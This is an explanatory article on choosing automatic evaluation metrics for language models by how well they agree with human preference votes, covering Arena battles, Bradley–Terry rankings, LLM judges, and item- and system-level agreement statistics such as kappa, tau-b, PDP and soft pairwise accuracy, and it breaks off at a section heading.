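# Choosing evaluation metrics for language models by their agreement with human votes

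## How responses, metrics and human votes are combined

Many of the requests people give language models have no single right answer, such as writing a cover letter, summarizing a contract or giving advice about a leaking boiler. Evaluators therefore compare models by human preference. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and votes for the better one. Collecting votes on every new version of a model takes time and money, so evaluators also use automatic metrics, which score a response or pick the better of two without a person. They find the metric that agrees best with the votes they have, then use it to rank models that nobody has voted on.

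A system is a language model, or a product built on one, whose responses are being evaluated. A battle consists of one prompt, the responses of two systems whose names the voter cannot see, and the vote between them. The best-known collection of battles belongs to Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 systems and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena lists a system there only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, according to the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A laboratory with twenty candidate versions of one model would need roughly 20,000 votes to rank them this way, and as many new votes after the next round of training.

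### From prompts to rankings

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides automatic ranking into four parts: the set of prompts, the model that evaluates the responses, the form of its evaluations, and the rule that turns them into one score per system.

Suppose 12 systems each respond to the same 500 prompts, producing 6,000 responses. A metric scores every response, since each additional score takes little compute, and the scores fill a table with one row per prompt and one column per system.

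The votes are structured differently, as a long list of entries, each with a prompt, two systems and an outcome. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so 500 prompts give 33,000 possible battles, and people will vote on only a small part of them. Arena visitors write their own prompts, so in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of 128,287 battles, prompts almost never recur from one pair of systems to another.

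Each source of judgement then yields its own ranking of the systems. For a metric that scores single responses, the evaluator can average each column of the table and sort the averages. For votes, the evaluator uses a statistical model to produce the ranking. Five metrics and one set of votes give six rankings of the same 12 systems. The evaluator compares each of the five automatic rankings with the human one, using a statistic for how closely they match (an agreement measure), and sorts the metrics by it. The evaluator then uses the top metric to assess new systems.

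A metric can be compared with human votes in several ways. In what Gao and colleagues call the standard set-up, the metric ranks systems on a fixed set of prompts, while the human ranking comes from Arena, where people voted on different prompts. An evaluator can also skip system rankings and count the battles in which the metric picked the same response as the person. Or the evaluator can apply the metric to the same battles the voters judged, then use one aggregation rule to turn both sets of choices into system rankings. A metric may do well on one of these comparisons and poorly on another.

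### What a metric takes in and gives out

Word-overlap metrics compare a response with a reference, which is a good response already written for the same prompt. More overlap gives a higher score. BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for machine translation, measures how many of the response's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the response is too short. ROUGE, published two years later for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference occurs in the response. These metrics take little compute, but they fail in simple ways. If the reference is "The trial did not cut deaths", the response "The trial did cut deaths" scores high because all its words occur in the reference, even though it says the opposite. "Mortality was unchanged" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference, although its meaning is similar.

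BERTScore also takes a response and a reference, but it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words in context. Words with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore matches each word of the response to the closest word of the reference and averages the similarities, then repeats this in the other direction and combines the two averages into one score. It can therefore count "mortality" as a close match for "deaths". A missing "not" may still lower the score very little, because the words around it match.

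Another family of metrics is trained on human judgments. COMET, a translation metric, scores a translation using the source sentence and usually a reference. Its developers trained it on human ratings of earlier translations. MetricX is trained similarly but predicts the amount of error, so lower scores are better. The counterpart for chatbots is the reward model, which gives a single score to one response to a prompt, without a reference. Arena trained one on millions of its own votes. The difference between the scores of two responses gives a probability that a voter would prefer the first.

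According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has used this reward model in a service named AutoEval since 30 July 2026. AutoEval takes real prompts from recent battles, collects a new system's responses, uses the reward model to generate votes, and adds those votes to the human votes on other systems. A provisional score is ready in under an hour, and human votes later replace it.

Judges are language models that evaluators prompt to do a rater's job. A judge can score one response to a prompt, say from 1 to 10, or compare two responses and return either the better one or a place on a five-step scale from "much worse" to "much better". Neither method needs a reference, which is a large part of the appeal for open-ended prompts. Comparing systems takes more judgments than scoring them. A judge's choice can depend on which response comes first, so evaluators run every comparison in both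 orders. With m prompts and n systems, Gao and colleagues count mn scores against mn(n − 1) comparisons, or 6,000 against 66,000 for 500 prompts and 12 systems.

### Forms of human judgement

Human judgements also come in several forms, and each leaves something out. Choosing between two responses is easiest for the voter. In the paper *Chatbot Arena*, which describes the site's original design, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose votes because they saw no way to hold a large and changing crowd to one grading standard. But a vote counts the same whether a response wins narrowly or by a wide margin, so most voting schemes add a tie option, and some distinguish two good responses from two bad ones.

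An absolute rating, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness, lets a person judge one response alone and records some information about how good it is. But one rater may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and such differences between raters can exceed the difference between systems. Expert error marking is more detailed. Professional translators, for instance, mark each faulty stretch of a translation, name the kind of error and rate its severity. A common scheme then assigns 5 penalty points to a major error and 1 to a minor one. This is slow and requires agreement on what counts as an error, which is easier to reach for a translated sentence than for a wedding speech.

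Gao and colleagues observe that data sets with careful human labels on individual responses are usually of higher quality than Arena's crowd votes but cover far fewer systems, and that some don't record which system wrote each response. Without that record, evaluators can't use the human labels to rank systems.

### How Arena collects votes

A visitor to Arena's battle mode types a prompt and sees responses from two systems side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The platform chooses the systems. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation before voting. Four buttons let the visitor vote for either response, call a tie, or say that neither is good. The site shows the systems' names only after the vote. The platform then draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle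 Mode*. Visitors can also compare two systems of their own choosing, but Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes on anonymous systems count towards the rankings.

The site has changed how it pairs systems for battles. At first it concentrated votes on systems of similar strength, and Chiang and colleagues worked out a rule that favours the pair for which one more vote would add the most precision. The April 2026 policy gives public systems roughly equal chances of being chosen, with extra battles for new and leading ones. Developers may also enter unreleased systems under code names, but every battle must include at least one public system.

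Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes have counted since 12 May, alongside those cast in battle mode. The prompts in these converted chats are longer and harder. Voters in them also favoured the response on the left and systems from the same company as the one they had been chatting with, and the site's analysts now correct for both biases.

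Nearly a quarter of the votes on Arena's two highest-rated systems in November 2026 were ties. Arena lists 4,273 and 20,779 votes for these systems, but 3,309 and 15,792 on the version of the leaderboard that leaves ties out. Leaving ties out also raises the top score from 1,526 to 1,550, presumably because ties pull every match-up towards even odds.

### From votes to a ranking of systems

Ranking systems by win rate, which is wins divided by battles, ignores who their opponents were. Suppose system A meets only B and wins 60 of 90 battles, while B also meets C, a weak system, and wins 240 of 300. A's win rate is 67%, and B's is 270 out of 390, or 69%. B ranks above A, although A won two-thirds of the battles between them.

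The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, deals with this by giving each system i a strength b_i and assuming that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

Equal strengths give a win probability of one half, and the odds of a win grow exponentially with the gap in strength. To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In the example, A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, so b_A − b_B = ln 2, about 0.69. B beats C at 4 to 1, so b_B − b_C = ln 4, about 1.39. The model now correctly ranks A first. It also predicts results for systems that were never paired, such as A and C. Their gap, b_A − b_C, is about 2.08, and 1/(1 + exp(−2.08)) is 0.89, so A should beat C in eight battles out of nine.

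The formula uses only differences between strengths, so the zero point is arbitrary. Leaderboards usually scale strengths so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, which makes one unit of b equal to about 174 points. On that scale, A leads B by 120 points. The top two systems on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 scored 1,527 and 1,520, and a seven-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%.

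Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, built a voting site where users submit their own data sets and compare two complete analyses. Over four months, they collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 systems. Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its battles and GPT-5.6 Sol won 78.6%, counting all the opponents each system happened to face. The fitted ratings put Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, or odds of about 2.15 to 1, so it should win about 68% of battles between the two.

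Fitting the model to votes from a site like Arena requires conventions for handling ties and for weighting pairs that the platform shows more often than others. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each system and drops the votes for "both bad". Chiang and colleagues divide the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing its pair, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate the fit. The code is public in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, and anyone can rerun it on the votes that the company has released.

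Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts ratings after each result, so the final ratings depended on the order of the votes. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, announced a change to Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes at once, in its update *Chatbot Arena* (2023) and reported much more stable ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists among the model's assumptions an unbiased sample of battles and a network of match-ups that links every pair of systems, directly or through other systems. The model also gives each system only one strength. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of strengths can reproduce the pattern, and the fit will be a compromise. Chiang and colleagues point out that one can still compute valid margins of error for the compromise in large samples, but that does not make a single number a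 good description of systems that are strong at different things.

Those margins matter when someone uses the human ranking as a standard. Next to each rank, Arena publishes a rank spread, which gives the best and worst places a system could hold if the true scores lay anywhere within their confidence intervals. In November 2026 the leading system's score had a margin of 10 points either way and the runner-up's had a margin of 5, and both systems had a rank spread from first to third. A metric that ranks the runner-up above the leader is therefore not clearly wrong.

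### One fixed opponent

Automatic judges can compare any pair of systems on any prompt, so an automatic leaderboard can avoid the uneven match-ups of a voting site. If every system is compared with every other on every prompt, they all face the same opponents, and the argument against win rates no longer applies. Gao and colleagues found that win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths then ranked the systems in mostly the same order. The drawback is the number of comparisons required, which was 66,000 in their study.

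AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used automatic leaderboards, need far fewer comparisons because they compare every system with one fixed reference system, such as GPT-4. (The reference system is a competing system, not a reference text of the kind BLEU needs.) The number of comparisons then grows in proportion to the number of systems, and each system's score is its win rate against the reference system. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model would not change the ranking, because with a single shared opponent a higher win rate always means a higher strength.

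Comparisons through a fixed reference become less precise when the systems are much better than the reference. If two systems beat it on 97% and 98% of 500 prompts, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the second should win about 60% of battles against the first. That is a lead of some 70 rating points, which would be hard to miss in direct comparisons. Against the reference, however, the difference is only 490 wins to 485, and changing the judge's verdict on five prompts would be enough to erase it. The results may also be less relevant, because the design never tests the two systems against each other. It assumes that whatever makes a response better than the old reference also makes it better than a rival's.

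### Two rankings that are easy to confuse

The process produces two rankings, one of systems by the quality of their responses and one of metrics by how well they reproduce human judgement. The two are easy to confuse when language models serve as judges, because the same model can appear in both. A model that writes excellent responses may be mediocre at predicting human votes.

Sun and colleagues ranked both systems and metrics. Their ranking of systems, based on all the human votes, puts Claude Opus 5 first, GPT-5.6 Sol second and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash third. They then had three judges vote on 500 of the same battles, and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each judge's choices and to the human votes on those battles. The results give a ranking of the judges, which serve as the metrics. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and around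 0 when they are unrelated.

| Judge | Human votes matched | Rank correlation with the human ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

The judges are in the same order in both columns. Their scores in the first column are close together, and a difference of one percentage point is only five battles out of 500. Their scores in the second are much further apart, but they are based on only 12 systems. The judges match two votes in three and still reorder the systems, perhaps partly because their disagreements with people are not random. In battles where the reports had different numbers of figures, voters chose the one with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. A system that draws a lot of charts would therefore do worse with all three judges than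 with human voters.

The table does not show which system analyses data best. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first in it but is not a safe substitute for the voters, because its ordering of the 12 systems still differs a good deal from theirs (correlation 0.643).

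## How agreement between a metric and human judgement is calculated

Item-level agreement compares a metric's results with human judgements one response or one battle at a time. System-level agreement turns the results and the judgements each into one score per system, then compares the two lists of scores. Evaluators can choose from several statistics at each level. These statistics count different things as mistakes, so the choice can change which metric ranks first.

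### Matching votes

The simplest item-level measure is accuracy, the share of battles in which the metric and the voter chose the same response:

accuracy = battles with the same choice / all battles

Accuracy gives every battle equal weight, however close the two responses were. It also doesn't measure the direction of the errors, which matters a lot for rankings.

A metric can reach high accuracy without much skill when one kind of answer is common. Suppose voters chose the longer response in 80 of 100 battles. A metric that always picks the longer response has an accuracy of 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

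kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected if the metric and the voters chose independently, each picking the longer response as often as they actually did. For the metric that always picks the longer response, p_o and p_e are both 0.80, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second metric picks the longer response in 60 of the 80 battles where voters did, and in 5 of the other 20. It matches 75 of the 100 votes, but its p_e is 0.59, so its kappa is 0.39. The metric that only measures length therefore has higher accuracy but lower kappa than the second metric.

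Kappa often changes the numbers without changing the order of the metrics. If the two categories are "left" and "right", and voters chose each half the time, p_e is 0.5 however often the metric picks each side, and kappa is 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 66% then becomes a kappa of 0.32. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports drops of about this size on MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, where the kappas of all 21 judges were 33.8 to 41.3 points below their raw match rates. The paper recommends chance correction by default, which is sensible for measuring how good a judge is. For choosing between judges, it matters mainly when the categories are unbalanced or when the judges use them in different proportions.

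Kappa is also hard to compare with a rank correlation, because kappa counts exact matches while a rank correlation depends only on order. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had two people and a judge rate 300 story completions from 1 to 5. The two people's average kappa with each other was 0.654, while the judge's average rank correlations with them were 0.601 and 0.564. The paper calls the gap small and takes it as support for using the judge. But if a person gives four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the rank correlation is 1 and kappa is −0.23. Measuring the gap requires the same statistic for human–human and human–judge agreement.

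### Matching more votes but ranking the systems wrongly

Suppose people prefer system P to system Q in 55 of 100 battles, and two judges vote on the same battles.

| | Picks P where people chose P (55 battles) | Picks P where people chose Q (45 battles) | Votes matched | Judge's result, P to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 70 to 30 |
| Judge 2 | 40 | 5 | 80 | 45 to 55 |

Judge 1 matches 40 of the votes for P and 15 of the votes for Q, a total of 55 out of 100, which is little better than chance. Judge 2 matches 40 of each, a total of 80. Judge 2 also has the higher kappa, at 0.60 compared with 0.06 for Judge 1. However, Judge 1 ranks P first, as the human voters did, while Judge 2 ranks Q first.

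This happens because a ranking depends on totals. P's total with a judge is its human total, minus the votes the judge moves from P to Q, plus the votes it moves from Q to P. For Judge 1, that is 55 − 15 + 30 = 70. For Judge 2, it is 55 − 15 + 5 = 45. Judge 2 makes only 20 errors, but 15 go against P and 5 favour it, so P loses a net 10 battles and its lead of 55 to 45 is reversed.

Judge 1 is a poor judge even though it gets the order right. Its errors raise P's total by 15, a larger shift than Judge 2's, and the order is right only because P was already ahead. If people had preferred Q by 55 to 45, the same shift would have put P first. Errors that cancel do less harm to a ranking than fewer errors that favour one system. For example, a judge that moves 20 votes from P to Q and 20 from Q to P matches only 60 votes but reproduces the result of 55 to 45 exactly.

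A bias toward one system is more likely to change the ranking when the systems are close. A net shift of more than 5 battles in 100 reverses a lead of 55 to 45, but reversing 70 to 30 takes a shift of more than 20. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites two studies in which judges' quality on single verdicts did not match their quality on system rankings. It also cites work on text ranking by Brocai and Becker, who found that disagreements were mostly on pairs of similar quality, which limits their effect on the ranking. Such errors may swap systems that are next to each other in the ranking, but they should rarely put a weak system above a strong one.

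### Ties and coarse scores

Voters on Arena often declare a tie, so an evaluator has to decide how to score a metric on those battles. Metrics also produce ties. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 often gives two responses the same score, but a trained metric whose scores have many decimal places almost never does.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of responses, with both responses in a pair written for the same prompt. They prefer one response in 70 pairs and call the other 30 ties. The judge gives equal scores in 20 of the 30 ties and in 20 of the 70 pairs where people had a preference. In the other 50 of those 70 pairs, it scores the response people preferred higher 45 times and lower 5 times. The trained metric never gives equal scores, and it scores the preferred response higher in 55 of the 70 pairs and lower in 15.

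| Rule | Judge | Trained metric |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out human ties; a metric's tie is wrong | 45/70 = 64% | 55/70 = 79% |
| Leave out human ties; a metric's tie is half right | 55/70 = 79% | 55/70 = 79% |
| Leave out human ties and the metric's ties | 45/50 = 90% | 55/70 = 79% |
| Keep all pairs; a matching tie is right | 65/100 = 65% | 55/100 = 55% |

The trained metric scores higher under one of the four rules, the judge under two, and they score the same under the other. None of the rules is absurd. The most generous one leaves out the metric's own ties, because returning ties on hard comparisons could then raise a metric's accuracy.

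Counting every tie as wrong can push a judge that uses few distinct scores below chance accuracy. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to pairs of translations, one that gave the speaker's gender correctly and one that didn't. A language-model judge that received only text could not hear the speaker, so one would expect an accuracy of about 50%. Its accuracy was 24% for Spanish, 17% for French and 16% for Italian, presumably because it often gave both translations the same score.

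Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, has a version for data with ties called tau-b. Let C be the number of pairs that the metric and people order the same way and D the number they order in opposite ways. Let T_h be the pairs that only people tie, T_m the pairs that only the metric ties, and T_hm the pairs that both tie. Then

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

In the example, tau-b is 0.62 for the judge and 0.48 for the trained metric. Pairs tied only by people or only by the metric lower the score by increasing the denominator. The formula leaves out pairs tied by both (T_hm), so predicting a tie that people also gave does not raise a metric's score. This was a minor problem with older metrics, which rarely produced ties, but it grew as translations improved and experts gave more of them the same perfect score.

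Google researchers therefore proposed a different measure in 2023, which credits matching ties:

acc_eq = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

On its own, this last rule in the table is unfair to metrics with finely graded scores, which would get every human tie wrong. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold. It tries many thresholds for each metric and keeps the one that gives the highest acc_eq. Suppose the best threshold for the trained metric turns its 35 closest pairs into ties, made up of 18 human ties, 10 pairs it had ranked wrongly and 7 it had ranked correctly. Its acc_eq rises from 55% to (48 + 18)/100 = 66%, above the judge's 65%. The judge can't be adjusted as finely, because its next threshold after zero is a whole point.

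In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested whether this flexibility gives fine-grained metrics an unfair advantage. They took GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark translation errors and so produces coarse scores, and added random noise to its scores that was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores. The noise carries no information about quality, so the noisy copy should do no better than the original. They then varied the share of human ties in the test data. With no human ties, the noisy copy would have come second among the metrics they compared and the original second to last, because the original could not avoid predicting ties, whereas the copy could avoid them by reducing its threshold almost to zero.

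Choosing thresholds on held-out data does not solve this. When Perrella and colleagues did so, metrics with fine-grained scores did worse if the held-out data had a very different share of ties from the test data. Calibration makes acc_eq usable for both fine-grained and coarse metrics, but a fine-grained metric's small lead over a coarse judge may come from the thresholds alone.

### Pooling responses or grouping them by prompt

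Where people have rated single responses, the evaluator has two tables of the same shape, with human ratings z and metric scores x for m prompts and n systems. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation between two lists of numbers is to a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(z − z̄)²)

where x̄ and z̄ are the averages. It rewards a metric for getting the relative size of differences right, and ignores the scale, so a metric that scores from 0 to 1 can correlate perfectly with ratings from 1 to 10.

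The evaluator can pool all mn responses into one long list and calculate a single correlation. Or the evaluator can calculate a correlation for each prompt, using only the n responses to it, and average the m results. The two methods can give opposite verdicts. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have ratings of 9 and 8, and two responses to a hard prompt have ratings of 3 and 2. A metric that gives 8 to everything written for the easy prompt and 3 to everything written for the hard one has a pooled correlation of 0.99. Within each prompt its scores are constant, so it contributes nothing to the choice between the two systems. (The correlation is then undefined, and evaluators usually count it as 0.)

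Perrella and colleagues trained a metric of this kind to predict a translation's quality from the source sentence alone. On Chinese–English data from the 2023 metrics competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, they ranked metrics by Pearson correlation with human ratings and gave statistically indistinguishable ones the same rank. The source-only metric ranked fourth, ahead of COMET, when they pooled the translations, but fourteenth and last when they grouped them by source sentence. GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4, rose from seventh to first. Perrella and colleagues suggest that metrics trained on human ratings learn which sentences tend to get poor translations, while GPT-4, which had no such training, gains nothing from pooling. XCOMET-Ensemble, a leading trained metric, correlated more strongly with the source-only metric (0.750) than with the human ratings (0.650).

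An evaluator who wants to filter out bad responses to any prompt needs scores that are comparable across prompts, and only pooling tests that directly. Grouping by prompt is better suited to comparing systems on the same prompts, and battles are grouped this way automatically.

Pooling seems to make results only slightly steadier, though steadiness is a common argument for it. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 correlation measures on 32 metrics and six data sets. They repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, ranked the metrics on each half and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The average tau was 0.774 with pooled Pearson correlations, the highest of the 12, and 0.768 with Pearson correlations grouped by prompt. Grouping by prompt is worth this small loss in steadiness because it removes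 the credit a metric gets for recognizing hard prompts.

Coarse scores affect correlations too. The same paper had GPT-4-Turbo score each summary from 1 to 5, up to ten times, and averaged the repeated scores, which produces finer values such as 3.7. Agreement with people rose under item-level Pearson and Spearman correlations, but hardly changed under Kendall's tau or any system-level measure. Whether running a judge ten times appears to improve on running it once may therefore depend on the measure.

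Grouping by prompt has a weakness of its own, because each correlation rests on few responses. If nine translations are perfect and one has a misplaced comma, that comma accounts for all the variation in the human ratings, and a metric that misses it scores as badly on that sentence as a metric that misses a serious mistranslation does on another. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose Pairwise Difference Pearson to avoid this. For every prompt and every two systems i and k, it takes the difference between the two metric scores, Δx = x_i − x_k, and the difference between the two human ratings, Δz = z_i − z_k. It then pools the differences from all prompts and calculates one correlation. Each pair enters in both orders, so the differences average zero and the formula becomes

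PDP = ΣΔxΔz / √(ΣΔx² ΣΔz²)

Suppose people rate two responses to one prompt 9 and 2, and two responses to another prompt 7 and 6. A metric scores the first pair 8 and 3 and the second pair 5 and 6, so it orders only the first pair correctly. The within-prompt correlations are 1 and −1, which average to 0, and 50% of the pairs are in the right order. PDP is 0.94 because it gives much more weight to the 7-point difference in human ratings than to the 1-point difference.

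DiIanni and Deutsch ranked 26 metrics on English–German data from WMT 2024, using each of four item-level measures. The table shows the ranks of six of the metrics. The last two are test metrics, like the source-only one above, and should rank low.

| Metric | Pearson, grouped | Pearson, pooled | Accuracy with tie calibration | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MetaMetrics | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
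| XCOMET-QE | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| BLEURT-20 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Sees only the translation | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Sees only the source | 25 | 13 | 25 | 25 |

XCOMET and MetaMetrics stay near the top however agreement is calculated, though they exchange first place. XCOMET-QE, which works without a reference translation, ranks second or eighth depending on the calculation. The metric that uses only the translation can measure whether it reads well, but not whether it means the same as the source. That metric ranks sixth by tie-calibrated accuracy and sixteenth by PDP.

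PDP and tie-calibrated accuracy differ partly in which errors they weight most. DiIanni and Deutsch constructed artificial metrics that each detected one kind of expert-marked error perfectly. A metric's score under PDP correlated more strongly with the severity of its error (a rank correlation of 0.74) than with the error's frequency (0.40). Under tie-calibrated accuracy, the score correlated more strongly with frequency (0.66) than with severity (0.30). PDP therefore suits an evaluator who cares most about serious mistakes. However, it is sensitive to a single extreme score, and it is of little use for battles because it needs ratings.

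### Comparing two rankings of systems

System-level measures compare one human score and one metric score for each of n systems. These scores can be average ratings, win rates or Bradley–Terry strengths. The simplest measure is Pearson's correlation between the two sets of scores. It is higher when the metric places a weak system far below a strong one, and reversing two nearly equal systems lowers it only slightly. But *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few outlying systems can dominate it.

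Spearman's correlation replaces each score by its rank and then applies Pearson's formula. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Squaring makes one system three places out of position worse than three systems each one place out. The size of the gaps between scores has no effect.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of systems instead. With C pairs in the same order in both rankings and D in opposite orders,

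tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of systems that the metric and the human votes put in the same order, C / (n(n − 1)/2). If no systems tie, tau = 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1, so the two always rank metrics identically. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) preferred pairwise accuracy because it matches the decision developers face about whether a new system is better than the old one. They left out the size of the differences partly because some metrics used different ranges of scores for different languages, so a gap of two points did not always mean the same thing.

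Tau and pairwise accuracy count every reversed pair equally, however far apart the two systems are in human win rate. Suppose the human win rates of four systems are 0.70 for A, 0.52 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.30 for D. One metric swaps B and C, and another swaps A and B. Each gets five of the six pairs right and one wrong, so both have a tau of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, a pairwise accuracy of 0.83 and a Spearman's correlation of 0.80. But only the second metric gets a clear difference wrong, since A leads B by 18 points. B and C are four points apart, and another round of votes might reverse their order.

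One remedy is to leave out the pairs of systems that people could not separate. In Kocmi and colleagues' data, COMET chose the better system in 83.4% of all 3,344 pairs, but in 96.5% of the 1,717 pairs where the difference in human judgement was statistically significant at the 5% level. Much of COMET's apparent error was thus on pairs where the human order was doubtful. Wei and Jia (2021) also point out, in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, that noise in the human labels keeps the achievable pairwise accuracy below 100%. An evaluator may instead want to calculate tau only on closely matched systems, because those are the hard cases.

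Soft pairwise accuracy, or SPA, keeps every pair but takes account of how certain each comparison is. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, define it as the average over all pairs of systems of

1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Each p is a p-value between 0 and 1 that measures the evidence for one system over the other. To calculate it for systems i and j, a program finds the difference between their average scores on the same prompts. It then randomly swaps the two systems' scores on some of the prompts and recalculates the difference, and does this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that favour i at least as strongly as the real data do. A value near 0 is strong evidence for i, a value near 1 is strong evidence for j, and 0.5 means no visible difference.

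A metric gets full credit for a pair only if its p-value equals the human one. It loses some credit if it favours the right system but shows little difference where people found a clear one, or if it shows a clear difference where people found almost none. The last row of this table gives each metric's SPA on the four systems, assuming that each metric gives the human win rates with two of them swapped and that each win rate comes from 100 separate battles. The p-values come from the normal approximation.

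| Measure | Metric that swaps B and C | Metric that swaps A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pearson | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| SPA | 0.93 | 0.74 |

For the metric that swaps B and C, the human p-value on that pair is about 0.29 and the metric's is 0.71, which lowers the agreement score for the pair by 0.43. For the metric that swaps A and B, the p-values on that pair are 0.004 and 0.996, which lowers the score by 0.99. This second metric also turns A's clear lead over C into a narrow one and B's narrow lead over C into a clear one.

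SPA also scores Judges 1 and 2 more cautiously. People preferred P by 55 to 45, which gives a p-value of 0.18, so the evidence for P is weak. Judge 1's result of 70 to 30 has a p-value close to 0, and Judge 2's result of 45 to 55 has a p-value of 0.86. SPA is therefore 0.82 for Judge 1, which exaggerates P's lead, and 0.32 for Judge 2. The judge whose errors cancel has the same 55 to 45 result as people, so it scores 1 even though it matches only 60 votes.

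P-values lie between 0 and 1, so SPA hardly distinguishes a clear lead from an enormous one, which limits the influence of outlying systems. The p-values also depend on the number of prompts. If a metric scores 5,000 prompts and people judge only 200, the metric's p-values will be close to 0 or 1 even for differences that the human data are too few to detect, and this lowers the metric's SPA. Both p-values should therefore come from the same prompts.

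Since 2007, WMT has changed its system-level measure from Spearman to Pearson to pairwise accuracy, and then to SPA in 2024. It adopted SPA partly because pairwise accuracy can take only a limited number of values. In the 2022 English–German data, 14 systems formed 91 pairs, and the 21 metrics had only 11 different accuracies, with five metrics tied on one of them. With SPA, all 21 metrics had different scores, and 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly, against 108 with pairwise accuracy. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) distinguishes all these agreement measures from its Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, which estimates how many human labels a metric can save.

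Real metrics can show the same reversal as Judges 1 and 2. Züfle and colleagues compared COMETKiwi, a trained metric, with Qwen2.5 Omni, a language model prompted as a judge, on the output of four English–Chinese speech translation systems. Both received the written transcripts. The judge had higher item-level agreement, with an average tau-b per source segment of 0.475 against 0.364. At system level, its SPA was 0.326, against 0.891 for COMETKiwi. Choosing by item-level agreement alone would therefore have selected the metric that ranked these systems worse. Four systems give only six pairs, so much of the gap in SPA may be due to chance.

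The result also depends on which systems are compared. In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) separate errors of meaning from errors of fluency in translation. If the systems differ mostly in meaning errors, those errors largely determine the human ranking, so metrics sensitive to meaning agree with it more closely. The same holds for fluency. The paper measures the balance between the two as β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²), where σ_a² and σ_f² are the variances of the systems' scores for meaning and fluency. It then calculates SPA with a weight on each system. These weights produce the balance the evaluator wants while staying as close to equal as possible. The same should apply to chatbots. If they are equally accurate but format their responses differently, a metric that mostly responds to formatting could agree best with human votes.

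System-level measures are the most directly relevant to the evaluator's question, but they are calculated from few data points. In the split-half test by Gao, Hu and colleagues, the average correlation between the two rankings of metrics was 0.698 with system-level Pearson and 0.486 with system-level Kendall's tau, compared with 0.768 for Pearson grouped by prompt. Their data sets had 5 to 16 systems each. Five systems form ten pairs, so one reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2.

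## What statistical theory says about using agreement to choose a metric

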